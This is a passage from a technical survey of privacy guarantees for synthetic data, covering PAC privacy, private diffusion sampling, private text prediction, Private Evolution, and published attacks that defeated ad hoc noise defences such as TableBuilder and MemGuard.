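The last column describes membership inference when half of a known group is in the dataset. Determining with certainty whether one person is in the dataset requires only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, so this inequality does not rule it out at a budget of 1 nat.

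PAC privacy is attractive because it doesn't require finding a sensitivity. The organisation runs the procedure on many simulated datasets and measures the covariance of the outputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. It then adds Gaussian noise, with more in the directions where the outputs vary more. For the average of 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 1, Xiao and Devadas needed a noise vector of length 0.28, compared with 17.7 under a bound that holds for any data. They also trained a small network without clipping to recognise handwritten digits. With the same budget, adding noise once to its 24,790 weights reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

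*Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) finds that this calibration adds more noise than necessary when the outputs are not normally distributed. Its improved calibration needed less noise than DP to publish the averages of two small datasets with the same limit on membership inference.

This method could in principle set the noise for finished images. If all 3,072 values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula requires noise of about 14 per value for a budget of 0.5. This is far below 207 but still ruins the image. Real images vary mostly in fewer directions, so they would need less noise. Leakage also adds up across releases, and the noise for T similar releases may have to grow by a factor of √T.

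PAC privacy has two main limits. It needs a data distribution that the organisation can simulate, although random subsets of a fixed dataset can supply one. Its budget also limits mutual information, which is an average, so a procedure can meet a small budget and still occasionally disclose someone's data completely. Suppose a procedure publishes Alice's location with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. If a million locations are equally likely, the mutual information is only 0.01 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.14 nats, a small budget. The same procedure satisfies DP only with a δ of about 0.01.

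### Adapting a diffusion model with PAC privacy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply PAC privacy to image generation in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*. They add noise to a small learned component instead of to the images. They start from a public diffusion model and train either a LoRA adapter or the embedding of a single new word on the private images. They repeat this training on 96 random resamples of the private data to estimate the covariance, then train once more and add noise to the result once. Every image comes from the noisy component, so the same privacy budget covers any number of images, as with DP-SGD.

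Their comparison with DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵ gave these results, where higher is better:

| Test | DP-SGD, ε = 3 | PAC, matched | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | PAC, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a photographed object (DreamBooth) | 0.140 | 0.232 | 0.149 | 0.352 |
| Similarity to a person's face (CelebA-HQ) | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.103 |
| Classifier accuracy, clothing (FashionMNIST) | 35.7% | 36.4% | 37.2% | 43.1% |
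| Classifier accuracy, satellite images (EuroSAT) | 33.1% | 33.4% | 35.5% | 39.6% |
| Classifier accuracy, blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 12.3% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

PAC privacy did better than the DP-SGD baseline throughout, though the differences in classifier accuracy at ε = 3 are well within the error margins. The baseline is also weak. Bie and colleagues' private GAN scored twice as high on FashionMNIST at a similar ε, although with a different model and test.

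Miao and colleagues choose the budget so that both guarantees allow the same success rate at only one value of q, the attacker's initial chance of success. For ε = 10, the budget is about 10 nats and this q is about 1 in 22,000, at which both guarantees let the attacker succeed almost every time. The guarantees differ at other values of q. If q is one in a million, DP with ε = 10 limits the attacker's final chance to 2.2%, while the PAC budget allows 76%. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026), which applies the idea to a model's predictions, also reports comparable DP parameters, but only as a familiar reference, because the two notions differ in meaning.

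In the face test, the quality score also measures disclosure. All 12 private photographs of each person show the same face, and a higher score means the synthetic images resemble that face more closely.

The theorem uses the true covariance of the trained component, but the algorithm estimates it from 96 runs. That estimate can show variation in at most 95 directions, while the word embedding in the face test has 768 dimensions. As written, the algorithm adds no noise in the remaining 673 or more directions, so the final training run's result in those directions is released unchanged. The shape of the noise also depends on the private images, and the theorem does not account for what that shape reveals about them.

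## Can the sampling process itself be made private?

Some samplers can be proved private without DP training or noise added to the finished samples. Sampling is already random, and this randomness can serve as the privacy noise if the organisation can calculate how much one record changes the probability of each output. Researchers have done this for simple statistical models, for a special diffusion sampler and for text generators that combine many records. Nobody has done it for an ordinarily trained image or route generator.

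### Samples from a normal distribution

Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler (2024) analyse the simplest case in *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data*. An agency holds n numbers, clips each to between −d and d, and calculates their mean. It then draws synthetic values from a normal distribution with this mean and a public variance σ². Each synthetic value is the clipped mean plus Gaussian noise, so drawing it is the same as running the Gaussian mechanism. Replacing one record changes the mean by at most 2d/n.

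They measure privacy with ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated DP, a version of DP suited to Gaussian noise. For one Gaussian release, ρ is half the square of the sensitivity divided by the noise, and the values for several releases add up. Releasing m synthetic values therefore costs

ρ = m · (2d/n)² / (2σ²)

In their example, the agency has 1,000 records clipped to between −4 and 4, and σ is 1. One record moves the mean by at most 0.008, so σ is 125 times the sensitivity. Each synthetic value adds 0.000032 to ρ, so a budget of ρ = 0.5 allows 15,625 values. This budget corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under Balle and Wang's exact condition. For ε = 1, the agency could release about 1,120 values, slightly more than the number of original records.

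The noise can be this small because each record has little effect on an average over 1,000 people. However, the synthetic values convey nothing about the private data except its mean. If the real data are not normally distributed, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the synthetic data will have the wrong distribution.

The proof fails if the agency estimates the variance from the private data. Suppose all 1,000 records are 0. The estimated variance is also 0, so every synthetic value is exactly 0. If one record changes to 4, the variance becomes 0.016 and a value of exactly 0 has probability zero. An observer can then tell from one synthetic value which dataset the agency used. Neunhoeffer and colleagues add that ρ would depend on the data, so publishing it would leak information. Clipping is also essential, as it was for the city's mean distance.

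Adding the noise once is cheaper than relying on fresh noise in every sample. In a Bayesian version of the method, the agency first draws a new mean from a normal distribution around the clipped mean, with variance σ²/n, and then samples around the new mean. If it draws the new mean only once, that draw is a Gaussian mechanism and everything afterwards is post-processing. The cost is

ρ = 2d² / (nσ²)

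which is 0.032 in the example, for any number of synthetic values. (The paper prints this formula with n in the numerator, which appears to be a slip.)

Neunhoeffer and colleagues expect similar results for several variables if their covariances are public, but expect the problem to be much harder if the covariances are unknown. They leave open whether synthesisers without a fixed formula for the distribution can have such guarantees.

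### A diffusion sampler with a known sensitivity

Many diffusion samplers add a little fresh Gaussian noise at each step while they remove the original noise. Cheng and colleagues use this fresh noise to protect privacy. In place of a trained denoiser, whose sensitivity is unknown, they use an empirical denoiser, a weighted average of the private images themselves. One step works as follows:

1. Weight each private image by how likely it is to have produced the current noisy image.
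2. Clip each weighted image to a length of at most C.
3. Average the clipped images and use the result to update the current image.
4. Add the sampler's usual Gaussian noise.

A true weighted average would also divide by the sum of the weights. That sum depends on the private data, so they use a public constant instead. With n private images, adding or removing one changes the clipped average by at most 2C/n. If the constant is 1, a step of size Δt at noise level t has the same privacy as a Gaussian mechanism in which one record moves the centre by

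μ = (2C/n) · √(2Δt/t³)

standard deviations. For a whole path, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares.

Because of the t³, the last steps, where little noise remains, add by far the most to ε. When every step uses the whole dataset, generating a single recognisable image gives ε ≈ 200. Stopping early enough to keep ε ≈ 1 leaves an image that looks like pure noise.

Cheng and colleagues make two changes to reduce this privacy loss. For each new image, they draw a small random block of private images and use the same block at every private step, because a fresh block at each step would keep pulling the image towards different content. Most records therefore don't influence a given image. For example, if the sampler generated 50,000 images using blocks of 25 from 50,000 records, each record would influence about 25 images. Amplification by subsampling applies once per image,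 because the sampler draws only one block.

The second change is to stop the private steps early, add some noise back, and let a public neural denoiser finish the image. These last steps are post-processing. For CIFAR-10, the denoiser is trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for CelebA, on a separate collection of faces.

For 50,000 generated images, the FID was 27.1 on CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of at most 11.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. On small CelebA faces, the FID was 25.7, with ε at most 6.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Both FIDs are worse than those of the best DP-trained models in the same comparison, which had FIDs of 8.4 and 14.3 at ε = 10.

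The public model may also account for most of the quality of these images. On CIFAR-10, a version with ε no higher than 0.3 still reached an FID of 30.4, so a much larger ε improved the result only slightly. Using smaller shares of the private data even improved the FID. One possible reason is that the published formula weights each image by a probability density in 3,072 dimensions. In the version that stops 65% of the way through, the noise level stays above about 0.5, where this density is below 10⁻³⁵⁰. The private images would therefore have no visible effect if the code followed the formula exactly. If the code rescales the weights, the proof has to cover the rescaling.

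The proof doesn't cover a neural denoiser trained on private images. Cheng and colleagues found that the neural and empirical denoisers move an image in nearly the same direction for about the first 55% of the steps and then diverge. Even if the two agreed perfectly, that would not bound how much one record can affect the network.

An ensemble offers a way around it. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier method by Sehwag and colleagues (2023), who train k denoisers on separate parts of the data, then clip and average their outputs. Each record affects only one denoiser, so its influence on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/k. But the organisation has to train all k networks, and Sehwag and colleagues left open how the privacy loss adds up over many released images.

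### Private prediction for text

Averaging works better for text, because a public language model can read private records in its prompt without any training. To choose each token, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. It then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, use this random choice as the privacy noise:

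1. Divide the private records into separate batches of about s records.
2. Put each record in a batch into its own prompt, which asks for similar text.
3. Shift and clip the scores from each prompt to lie between −c and c, and average them over the batch.
4. Pick the next token using the average scores, add it to every prompt, and repeat.

One record changes any average score by at most c/s. Picking an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score is a standard DP method called the exponential mechanism. Here each token costs

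ρ = ½ · (c/(sτ))²

Amin and colleagues got good text with s = 250, c = 10 and τ = 2, which gives ρ = 0.0002 per token. By their conversion formula, generating 100 tokens gives an ε of about 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and generating 1,000 tokens gives about 3.5. Each record belongs to only one batch, so the privacy losses don't add up across batches. For this to hold, a record's batch must depend only on that record, for example through a hash of its text.

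Many tokens, such as punctuation and common phrases, are easy to predict without private data. The method therefore also runs the same model with a public prompt and uses a noisy test to compare the two predictions. If they are close, it takes the token from the public prediction, and that token doesn't count towards the limit on private tokens. In an experiment at ε = 1 on film records with a fixed format, this raised the share of correctly formatted records from 74% to 93% and the number of records generated from 94 to 893.

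Earlier private prediction methods produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels. Amin and colleagues generated from 2,500 film reviews at ε = 1 to 200,000 business reviews at ε = 10. Classifiers trained on this text were less accurate than those trained on text from the best DP fine-tuned models.

With little data, however, private prediction does better than DP fine-tuning. *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) compares the two approaches on 1,000 news articles. GPT-3 classified news with 80.1% accuracy when its prompt contained examples from private prediction, and 68.1% with examples from DP fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has to protect the whole model however little text the organisation needs, while private prediction uses privacy budget only for the text it releases.

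### Clipping only what the private records add

Most of a token's score reflects general knowledge of language, which needs no protection. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, therefore clip only the difference between the private and public scores. With B private records, the score of each token becomes

public score + (1/B) · Σ clip(private score − public score)

where the clipping limit is C. Replacing a record with an empty text changes this score by at most C/B, and a text of T tokens costs

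ρ = TC² / (2B²τ²)

The differences vary about a tenth as much as the scores, so a much smaller C is enough. For 500 tokens at ε = 10, one record may change a token's score by a little less than 0.1. Seven records that agree can change it by about 0.6, enough to nearly double the token's odds.

Text generators usually choose only among the k highest-scoring tokens, because unlikely tokens often produce nonsense. If this list depends on the private records, changing one record can remove a token from it. That token then becomes impossible to generate, so the privacy loss is infinite, as with noise inside a ball that moves with the data. Vinod and colleagues build the list from the public scores instead. They lower the cut-off by 2C/B to include every token that any one private record could have pushed into the top k, which adds only about ten tokens.

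They tested the method on hospital discharge summaries using MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are. At ε = 10, the method scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 model calls per token, while the method of Amin and colleagues needed 64 to 128 calls to reach 70–72%. But the same language model scored 68.6% without any private records, so the private data added only a few points. At ε = 1 with seven records per text, the score was 66.9%, slightly worse than using no private data.

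The average of very different texts may resemble none of them. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, ran the 2024 method on business reviews with no privacy protection. The generated reviews had a MAUVE score of 0.13, compared with 0.87 for real reviews. A different version of the model and better prompts raised the score to 0.46, and grouping similar reviews into the same batch raised it to 0.65. The groups can come from public data, and a noisy count of the records in each group adds only about 0.1 to ε. The paper also replaces the average score with the median, which barely moves when the records agree. However, the resulting guarantee depends on the data and the output, so it is weaker than standard DP, which fixes ε in advance.

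Long texts still require a large privacy budget. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that with a fixed total budget, each extra token leaves less for the others, so the private records contribute less to each choice. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark of private text generation, reports an attempt to recreate PSYTAR, a collection of patients' reviews of psychiatric drugs. About 90% of the tokens had to come from the private predictions, and the budget ran out before the text could represent the whole dataset. *EPSVec* (2026) avoids this limit by summarising what is distinctive about the private texts in a single vector. It adds noise to the vector once and can then generate any number of texts of any length.

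### Private Evolution: noise on votes

Private Evolution, which Lin, Gopi and colleagues introduced in 2023, never gives the private data to the generator. A public model proposes samples, and the private records vote on them:

1. Ask the public model for a set of random candidates.
2. Let each private record vote for the candidate most similar to it.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every candidate's vote count.
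4. Select candidates in proportion to their noisy counts.
5. Ask the public model for variations of the selected candidates, and repeat from step 2.

Only the vote counts depend on the private data. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) writes the release in each round as

noisy counts = Σ votes + N(0, σ²I)

Adding or removing a record changes one count by 1, so the L2 sensitivity is 1. Replacing a record can move a vote from one candidate to another, which raises the sensitivity to √2. After G rounds, the total privacy loss under add-or-remove is that of one Gaussian mechanism with μ = √G/σ. Later variations are post-processing, so the organisation can generate any number of them without further privacy loss.

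The noise can be small compared with the counts. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses ten rounds on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, with 5,000 synthetic reviews per round. If these 5,000 are the candidates, each receives 380 votes on average:

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise, in votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.34 |
| 2 | 8.03 |
| 4 | 4.24 |

With only 1,000 private reviews and the same 5,000 candidates, the average would be 0.2 votes, and the noise would decide almost everything.

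Private Evolution has some of the best published results for images. Cheng and colleagues list these scores for CIFAR-10:

| Method | ε | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Private Evolution | 0.67 | 7.87 |
| DP-LDM, a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD | 10 | 8.4 |
| Private empirical denoiser | at most 11.4 | 27.1 |

The method works well only if the public model can already produce something close to the private data. Vinod and colleagues found that a text version was competitive with their own method on Yelp reviews, which are common online, but much worse on hospital notes.

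*Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by evolving captions instead of images. In each round, a public model turns the candidate captions into images, and each private image counts as a vote for the nearest one. At ε = 1, this reduced the FID on bedroom photographs from 40.4 to 26.7. For celebrity faces, the FID was 33.3, compared with 57.0 for DP fine-tuning.

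Newer methods also do better on text. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) trains a small language model on synthetic medical abstracts and measures how accurately it predicts the next token. Accuracy was 32.7% with the paper's own method and about 22.2% with Private Evolution at the same privacy settings. Training on the real abstracts gave 34.6%.

*Private Evolution Converges* (2025) notes that a simulator can supply the candidates too. A city could therefore generate routes with a traffic simulator and use its residents' real routes to vote on them. Alice's farmhouse would appear only if the simulator generated it, and the noise would hide her vote. But a resident with 380 recorded routes would have 380 votes, so the city would have to limit the votes per person or add much more noise.

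### Does it help to keep the model secret?

An organisation that trains with DP can release samples and keep the weights secret. By post-processing, the samples have at least as strong a guarantee as the weights, and they may reveal less about the training data. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) study this possibility for linear regression, where the model is a matrix of weights, in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*. They add Gaussian noise to the weights and multiply the result by an input, or seed, to produce each sample.

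If an attacker chooses the seed, hiding the weights may not help at all. Suppose one record shifts the weights in a certain direction. A seed that points in the same direction carries the whole shift into the output, and the ratio of the shift to the noise is the same there as in the weights. For every fixed seed, there are neighbouring datasets for which one sample leaks as much as the entire model. Services that let customers control the generator's input should therefore not count on any benefit from hiding the weights.

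Random, secret seeds do help. Each output number is then a sum of d noisy weights multiplied by d random inputs. When d is large, this sum is close to a normal distribution with mean zero, and the private record changes only its variance, by a small amount. For a sample that is a single number, the privacy loss falls to about 1/(2d) of the loss from releasing the model. For l samples of n numbers each, the fraction is about

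nl / (2(d − n))

Here the privacy loss is the Rényi divergence, which Rényi accountants for DP-SGD also use. With d = 1,000 and ten numbers per sample, releasing 100 samples causes about half the privacy loss of releasing the whole model, and the benefit disappears at about 200 samples. Both estimates come from the normal approximation, and the proven bounds are weaker.

It seems natural that an attacker with unlimited samples could reconstruct the model and remove any benefit. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, show that this is wrong for linear generators. With normally distributed seeds, even infinitely many samples reveal only VᵀV, where V is the matrix of noisy weights. Rotating the weights leaves VᵀV unchanged, so the attacker never learns their orientation. When one record has a small effect, the remaining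 fraction of the privacy loss is at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

where R is the length of the weights before noise, in units of the noise's standard deviation:

| R | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 96% | 67% | 17% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 95% |

The small percentages probably don't apply to a useful model. With one output number, the noise added to the weights has a length of about √d. If the weights are equally long, the formula gives about two thirds, and a useful model should have weights longer than its noise, which makes the percentage higher. In the worst case, there is no benefit unless the organisation limits the length of the weights, for example by clipping them.

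It is unknown whether deep generators offer the same benefit. The 2026 paper calls their privacy loss after sampling intractable, and instead tests small VAEs trained with DP-SGD. The test used an attack to identify which of two neighbouring datasets had produced the samples. The attack's success rate soon levelled off as the number of samples grew, and it was lower for VAEs with a larger latent space. These results resemble the linear theory, but they are not a proof, and the data had only eight possible records.

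These theorems also assume that the weights already contain calibrated noise. They reduce a known privacy loss, so they don't apply to an ordinarily trained generator, whose privacy loss is unknown. Keeping the weights and seeds secret would still leave Alice's location in 1% of the samples.

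## What have attacks and audits shown about ad hoc noise?

Attackers have repeatedly defeated ad hoc noise, either by averaging it away or by using an output that the noise did not protect. Several other defences looked private only because their designers tested them with weak attacks or on typical records.

### TableBuilder: averaging away bounded noise

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets people query census data through an online tool called TableBuilder. A user can ask, for example, how many people in their twenties live in a certain suburb, and the tool returns the count plus a small random whole number. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) showed how to remove this noise.

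The algorithm behind the tool already had defences against simple attacks. It kept the noise within a fixed range, such as −2 to 2, and replaced very small counts with 0. If two queries covered exactly the same people, it added the same noise to both, so repeating a query revealed nothing new.

The attack gets fresh noise by splitting a group in many different ways. Suppose a user wants the population of a suburb and the tool offers ten age groups. The user can ask for the number of people under 30 and the number aged 30 or over, then for the number in their twenties or fifties and the number in all other age groups. Each pair of answers adds up to the population plus two noise values. The noise is new each time because every query covers a different set of people. There are 511 ways to split ten age groups in two.

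If the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, its variance is 2. The sum of a pair has variance 4, and the average of 200 such sums has variance 4/200, so its standard deviation is 0.14. The true count is a whole number, so rounding the average gives the right answer unless the error exceeds 0.5, which happens about four times in 10,000. To find one small count, the attacker runs the procedure on a larger group with and without the people in question, and subtracts one result from the other.

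Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on synthetic data, through a programming interface to the same algorithm, because they considered it unethical to attack the real census. They tried to recover the counts for all 107 values in one column, with noise of up to ±2:

| Queries per value | Counts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| 100 | 104 of 107 |
| 254 | 106 of 107 |
| 400 | 107 of 107 |

The recovered counts included six that the algorithm had hidden by returning 0. On an extract from the 1994 US census with noise of up to ±5, 500 queries per value recovered about 93% of the counts.

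Keeping the noise range secret did not help either. An attacker can ask for the number of men, the number of women and the total in many groups. Adding the first two answers and subtracting the third cancels the true counts and leaves only a combination of three noise values, which is at most three times the range. With about 200 comparisons, the attacker can work out a range of ±5 from the largest result with 95% probability.

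The bureau acknowledged the problem and planned to limit each user's queries, monitor use of the tool and give unregistered users only highly aggregated data. Asghar and Kaafar doubted a limit would work, because 100 queries per value already removed most of the noise when it was bounded by ±2. They recommended making the noise grow with the square root of the number of queries, as DP mechanisms do.

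### When averaging works on generated samples

Suppose an attacker has m noisy copies of the same value x, each with independent noise of mean zero and standard deviation σ. The variances of independent noise values add, so their sum has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m to get the average divides its standard deviation by m, which gives

√(mσ²) / m = σ/√m

An attacker can use this on a generator's samples if many of them are noisy copies of the same record. In the farmhouse example, 1% of samples are copies of Alice's location. Laplace noise with a scale of 50 m has a standard deviation of about 71 m. A release of 1,000 samples contains about ten copies, and their average has an error of about 22 m in each coordinate. With 100,000 samples, the error falls to about 2 m. The attacker can easily pick out the copies because no other samples come from within 5 km.

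In a city centre, the samples near an address may come from hundreds of people's records. Averaging those samples gives the centre of the neighbourhood, which identifies nobody. So averaging is most dangerous for isolated records and records the generator copies often.

Averaging samples can't remove noise they all share, such as the noise DP-SGD adds during training. Someone who averages a million samples learns more precisely what the noisy model produces, but can't recover the model that training without noise would have produced.

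Noise with a sharp limit is even easier to remove. Suppose the noise on each coordinate is uniform between −r and r. Instead of averaging, the attacker can take the midpoint between the smallest and largest of the m copies, which has a standard deviation of

r · √(2 / ((m + 1)(m + 2)))

The midpoint's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of copies, instead of 1/√m for the average. With r = 100 metres and 100 copies, the midpoint has an error of about 1.4 metres, compared with 5.8 metres for the average.

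### MemGuard: noise on the scores but not on the label

Other attackers ignore the noisy output and use other information. A classifier usually returns a confidence score for each possible label, and it tends to be more confident about the records it was trained on, so an attacker can use the scores for membership inference. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding noise to the scores to prevent this.

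In MemGuard, the defender trains its own membership classifier and searches for a noise vector that reduces this classifier to random guessing. The defender then adds the vector to the scores with a probability chosen to keep their average change within a budget. The noise never changes which label has the highest score, because even a 1% loss of accuracy might be unacceptable in medicine or finance.

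In tests on three datasets, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of existing attacks more than other defences did for the same change in the confidence scores, but those attacks all relied on the scores.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, used only the predicted label, which MemGuard leaves unchanged. The simplest attack of this kind guesses that a record was in the training data if the classifier labels it correctly. On an equal mix of training and other records, its success rate is

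½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training data and 70% on new data would give a success rate of 65%.

The stronger label-only attacks measure how stable the classifier's label is when the image changes. The attacker submits rotated, shifted or noisy versions of an image and counts how often the label stays the same, or searches for the smallest change that flips it. Training images can usually be changed more before their label flips. In a simple linear classifier with two labels, the distance to the point where the label flips determines the confidence score exactly, so an attacker can work out the score that MemGuard hides. The same idea works on neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the label-only attacks matched an attack that used the full scores, and MemGuard barely affected them.

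In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, Li and Zhang (2020) also developed two attacks that used only labels and got past most of the defences tested.

These attacks have limits. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small training sets, which models overfit heavily, and up to 10,000 queries on data other than images. *OSLO* (2024), which presents a newer label-only attack, notes that the earlier ones detect few records at low false alarm rates. Even so, MemGuard gave little protection against an attacker who ignored the scores. Of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested, only DP training and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, meaningfully reduced leakage.

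Noise added to a generated route can have the same weakness. If it blurs only the coordinates, an attacker can still use the departure time and the order of stops.

### The dispute over "Privacy for Free"

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a small set of synthetic images that can train a classifier fairly well. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued in *Privacy for Free* that condensation also protects the original images, without the loss of quality that DP causes. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

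The study measured privacy by an attack's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its success rate exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was 92.8% against a classifier trained on a random 1% of the real images, and 1.06% against one trained on the same number of condensed images that had started as random noise.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found that the two figures came from different tests. The attacker had to classify images from the whole dataset for condensation, but only had to distinguish images in the random subset from an equal number outside it for the subset. A classifier trained on 1% of the images can't reveal much about the other 99%, so the attack does far worse on the whole dataset. When Carlini and colleagues tested the subset the same way as condensation, the attacker's advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%. Condensation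 therefore had no statistically significant benefit over discarding most of the data.

Dong and colleagues had acknowledged that they changed the attack setting slightly. In the easier test, they also attacked condensed images that had started as real ones. The attack's advantage on CIFAR-10 was 64%, lower than for the random subset. On FashionMNIST, however, it was 84%, compared with 21% for the subset.

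Carlini and colleagues then tested the method on two neighbouring datasets. Both were copies of CIFAR-10 with most of one class removed, leaving one image of that class in the first dataset and two in the second. They condensed each dataset, starting from random noise, and trained many classifiers on the results. They then queried the classifiers on the extra image and correctly identified which dataset had been condensed every time.

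The original paper also gave a theoretical argument, based on the assumption that training produces each possible model with probability proportional to e^(−total loss). This is the exponential mechanism, which already satisfies DP if the loss has a limited range, so the argument's premise already contained much of the privacy it was meant to prove. Ordinary training is not known to produce models with these probabilities.

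Carlini and colleagues also compared condensation with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. The last row gives results from two earlier papers:

| Method | Accuracy | Proven ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 59% | None | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, better networks | 64% and 66% | 2 | Below 0.8% |

At ε = 8, the measured advantage was higher than for condensation, although Carlini and colleagues consider the difference within the margin of error. The models with ε = 2 are stronger evidence because they were more accurate than condensation and had a proven guarantee.

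### Other synthetic data defences against DP-SGD

*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, ICLR 2025) compared more defences under a stricter test. Each defence trains a classifier on a proxy for the private images, such as a chosen subset or synthetic images. For each defence, Zhao and Zhang trained 32 classifiers and attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images, each of which was in the training data of half the classifiers. They gave these images wrong labels, which a classifier can learn only by memorising them, so that the images could stand in for the most exposed records.

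| Method | Accuracy | Detections at 0.1% false alarms | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 100% | 1× |
| Subset of informative images | 92.6% | 72.9% | 2.9× |
| Synthetic images labelled by a private model | 92.1% | 43.4% | 2.9× |
| Fine-tuned diffusion model | 82.6% | 12.7% | 385× |
| Condensation, starting from unrelated images | 80.4% | 0.18% | 40× |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 90.4% | 9.3% | 1.9× |
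| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 83.3% | 0.40% | 0.4× |

Condensation from unrelated images leaked slightly less than either DP-SGD model, but it was less accurate and took about 100 times as long as the faster DP-SGD model. Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the defences offered a better trade-off than DP-SGD.

Their results partly support Dong and colleagues. When the disputed condensation method started from random noise, the detection rate was only 0.24% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is close to guessing. Its accuracy was 72.5%. When it started from private images, the detection rate rose to 18%. Condensation from noise may therefore leak little on ordinary datasets, but the test on neighbouring datasets shows that this is not guaranteed.

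The measured risk also depends on which records the attack targets. In a separate experiment with a random subset of the data, the attack detected 5% of typical images and 33% of mislabelled ones. An average over typical images would have hidden most of the risk to the mislabelled ones.

### Proofs can fail too

A method that claims DP may have a faulty proof. *SoK: Can Trajectory Generation Combine Privacy and Utility?* (Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 trajectory methods with this problem, drawing on earlier work by Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, who found errors in several influential papers.

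Five of the methods add noise only to values that occur in the data. Suppose a city publishes how many residents took each route, and adds noise to the count of every route that somebody took. If only Alice took a certain route, its count is noisy when her record is in the data and exactly 0 when it is not. Any nonzero count therefore reveals that her record is in the data, which is the same reason that noise in a moving ball fails. A correct method must also add noise to the counts of routes nobody took, but a city has an enormous number of possible routes.

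Six methods misuse the exponential mechanism by building its list of options from the private data. The list has to be the same for every dataset, because otherwise one record can add an option that would be impossible without it.

The remaining method, DP-TrajGAN, adds noise to real routes before its generator uses them. But its discriminator receives the real routes without noise and sends feedback to the generator, so private data still reaches the generator.

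Such errors can spread to later work. The DP guarantees claimed for two trajectory generators depended on passing their output through an older method whose proof was faulty.

A method can also have a correct proof but protect too small a unit. Some methods protect each location on a route separately, although the locations are closely related. The RAoPT attack has worked against such methods. It trains a neural network on pairs of noisy and real routes to undo the zigzags that the noise creates. Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues also used it on LSTM-TrajGAN, which has no DP guarantee. The attack moved the synthetic routes more than 20% closer to the real ones on New York check-ins, and 33–50% closer on GeoLife.

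They therefore recommend testing trajectory methods with real attacks even when a proof exists. Tests can also catch software errors, as they did in several DP libraries.

### Why a good similarity score or a failed attack proves little

Ganev and De Cristofaro explain that the usual version of the distance-to-closest-record test compares only the 5th percentile of the distances. The synthetic data passes if its 5th percentile is no smaller than that of real records the model never saw. A second test counts exact copies, and a third uses a ratio of distances, much like diffGHOST's memorisation test.

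The distance test uses the 5th percentile, so it can miss leaks in up to 5% of the samples. For example, it can still pass if 1% of samples show Alice's exact location. Adding 50 m of noise would also remove the exact copies that the second test counts.

Ganev and De Cristofaro construct an example that passes all three tests. The training set has ten records, and the synthetic data consists of three unusual training records, moved slightly, plus 70 copies of a point at the centre. The three exposed records make up 4.1% of the 73 synthetic records, so they do not affect the 5th percentile. Another example also passes, even though its synthetic data is an exact copy of the real records held back for comparison and so publishes those people's data in full.

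Inspecting the synthetic data is also an unreliable way to check for leaks. In Zhao and Zhang's experiments, one synthetic image looked nothing like a private image, with a similarity of 0.17 on a scale where identical images score 1. But the private model gave both images almost the same output scores, so a second model trained on those scores could learn what the first had memorised.

Membership inference attacks can also miss visible leaks. When one condensation method started from private images, the attack detected only 1.5% of the targets at a 0.1% false alarm rate, even though the synthetic images were visibly close to the private ones.

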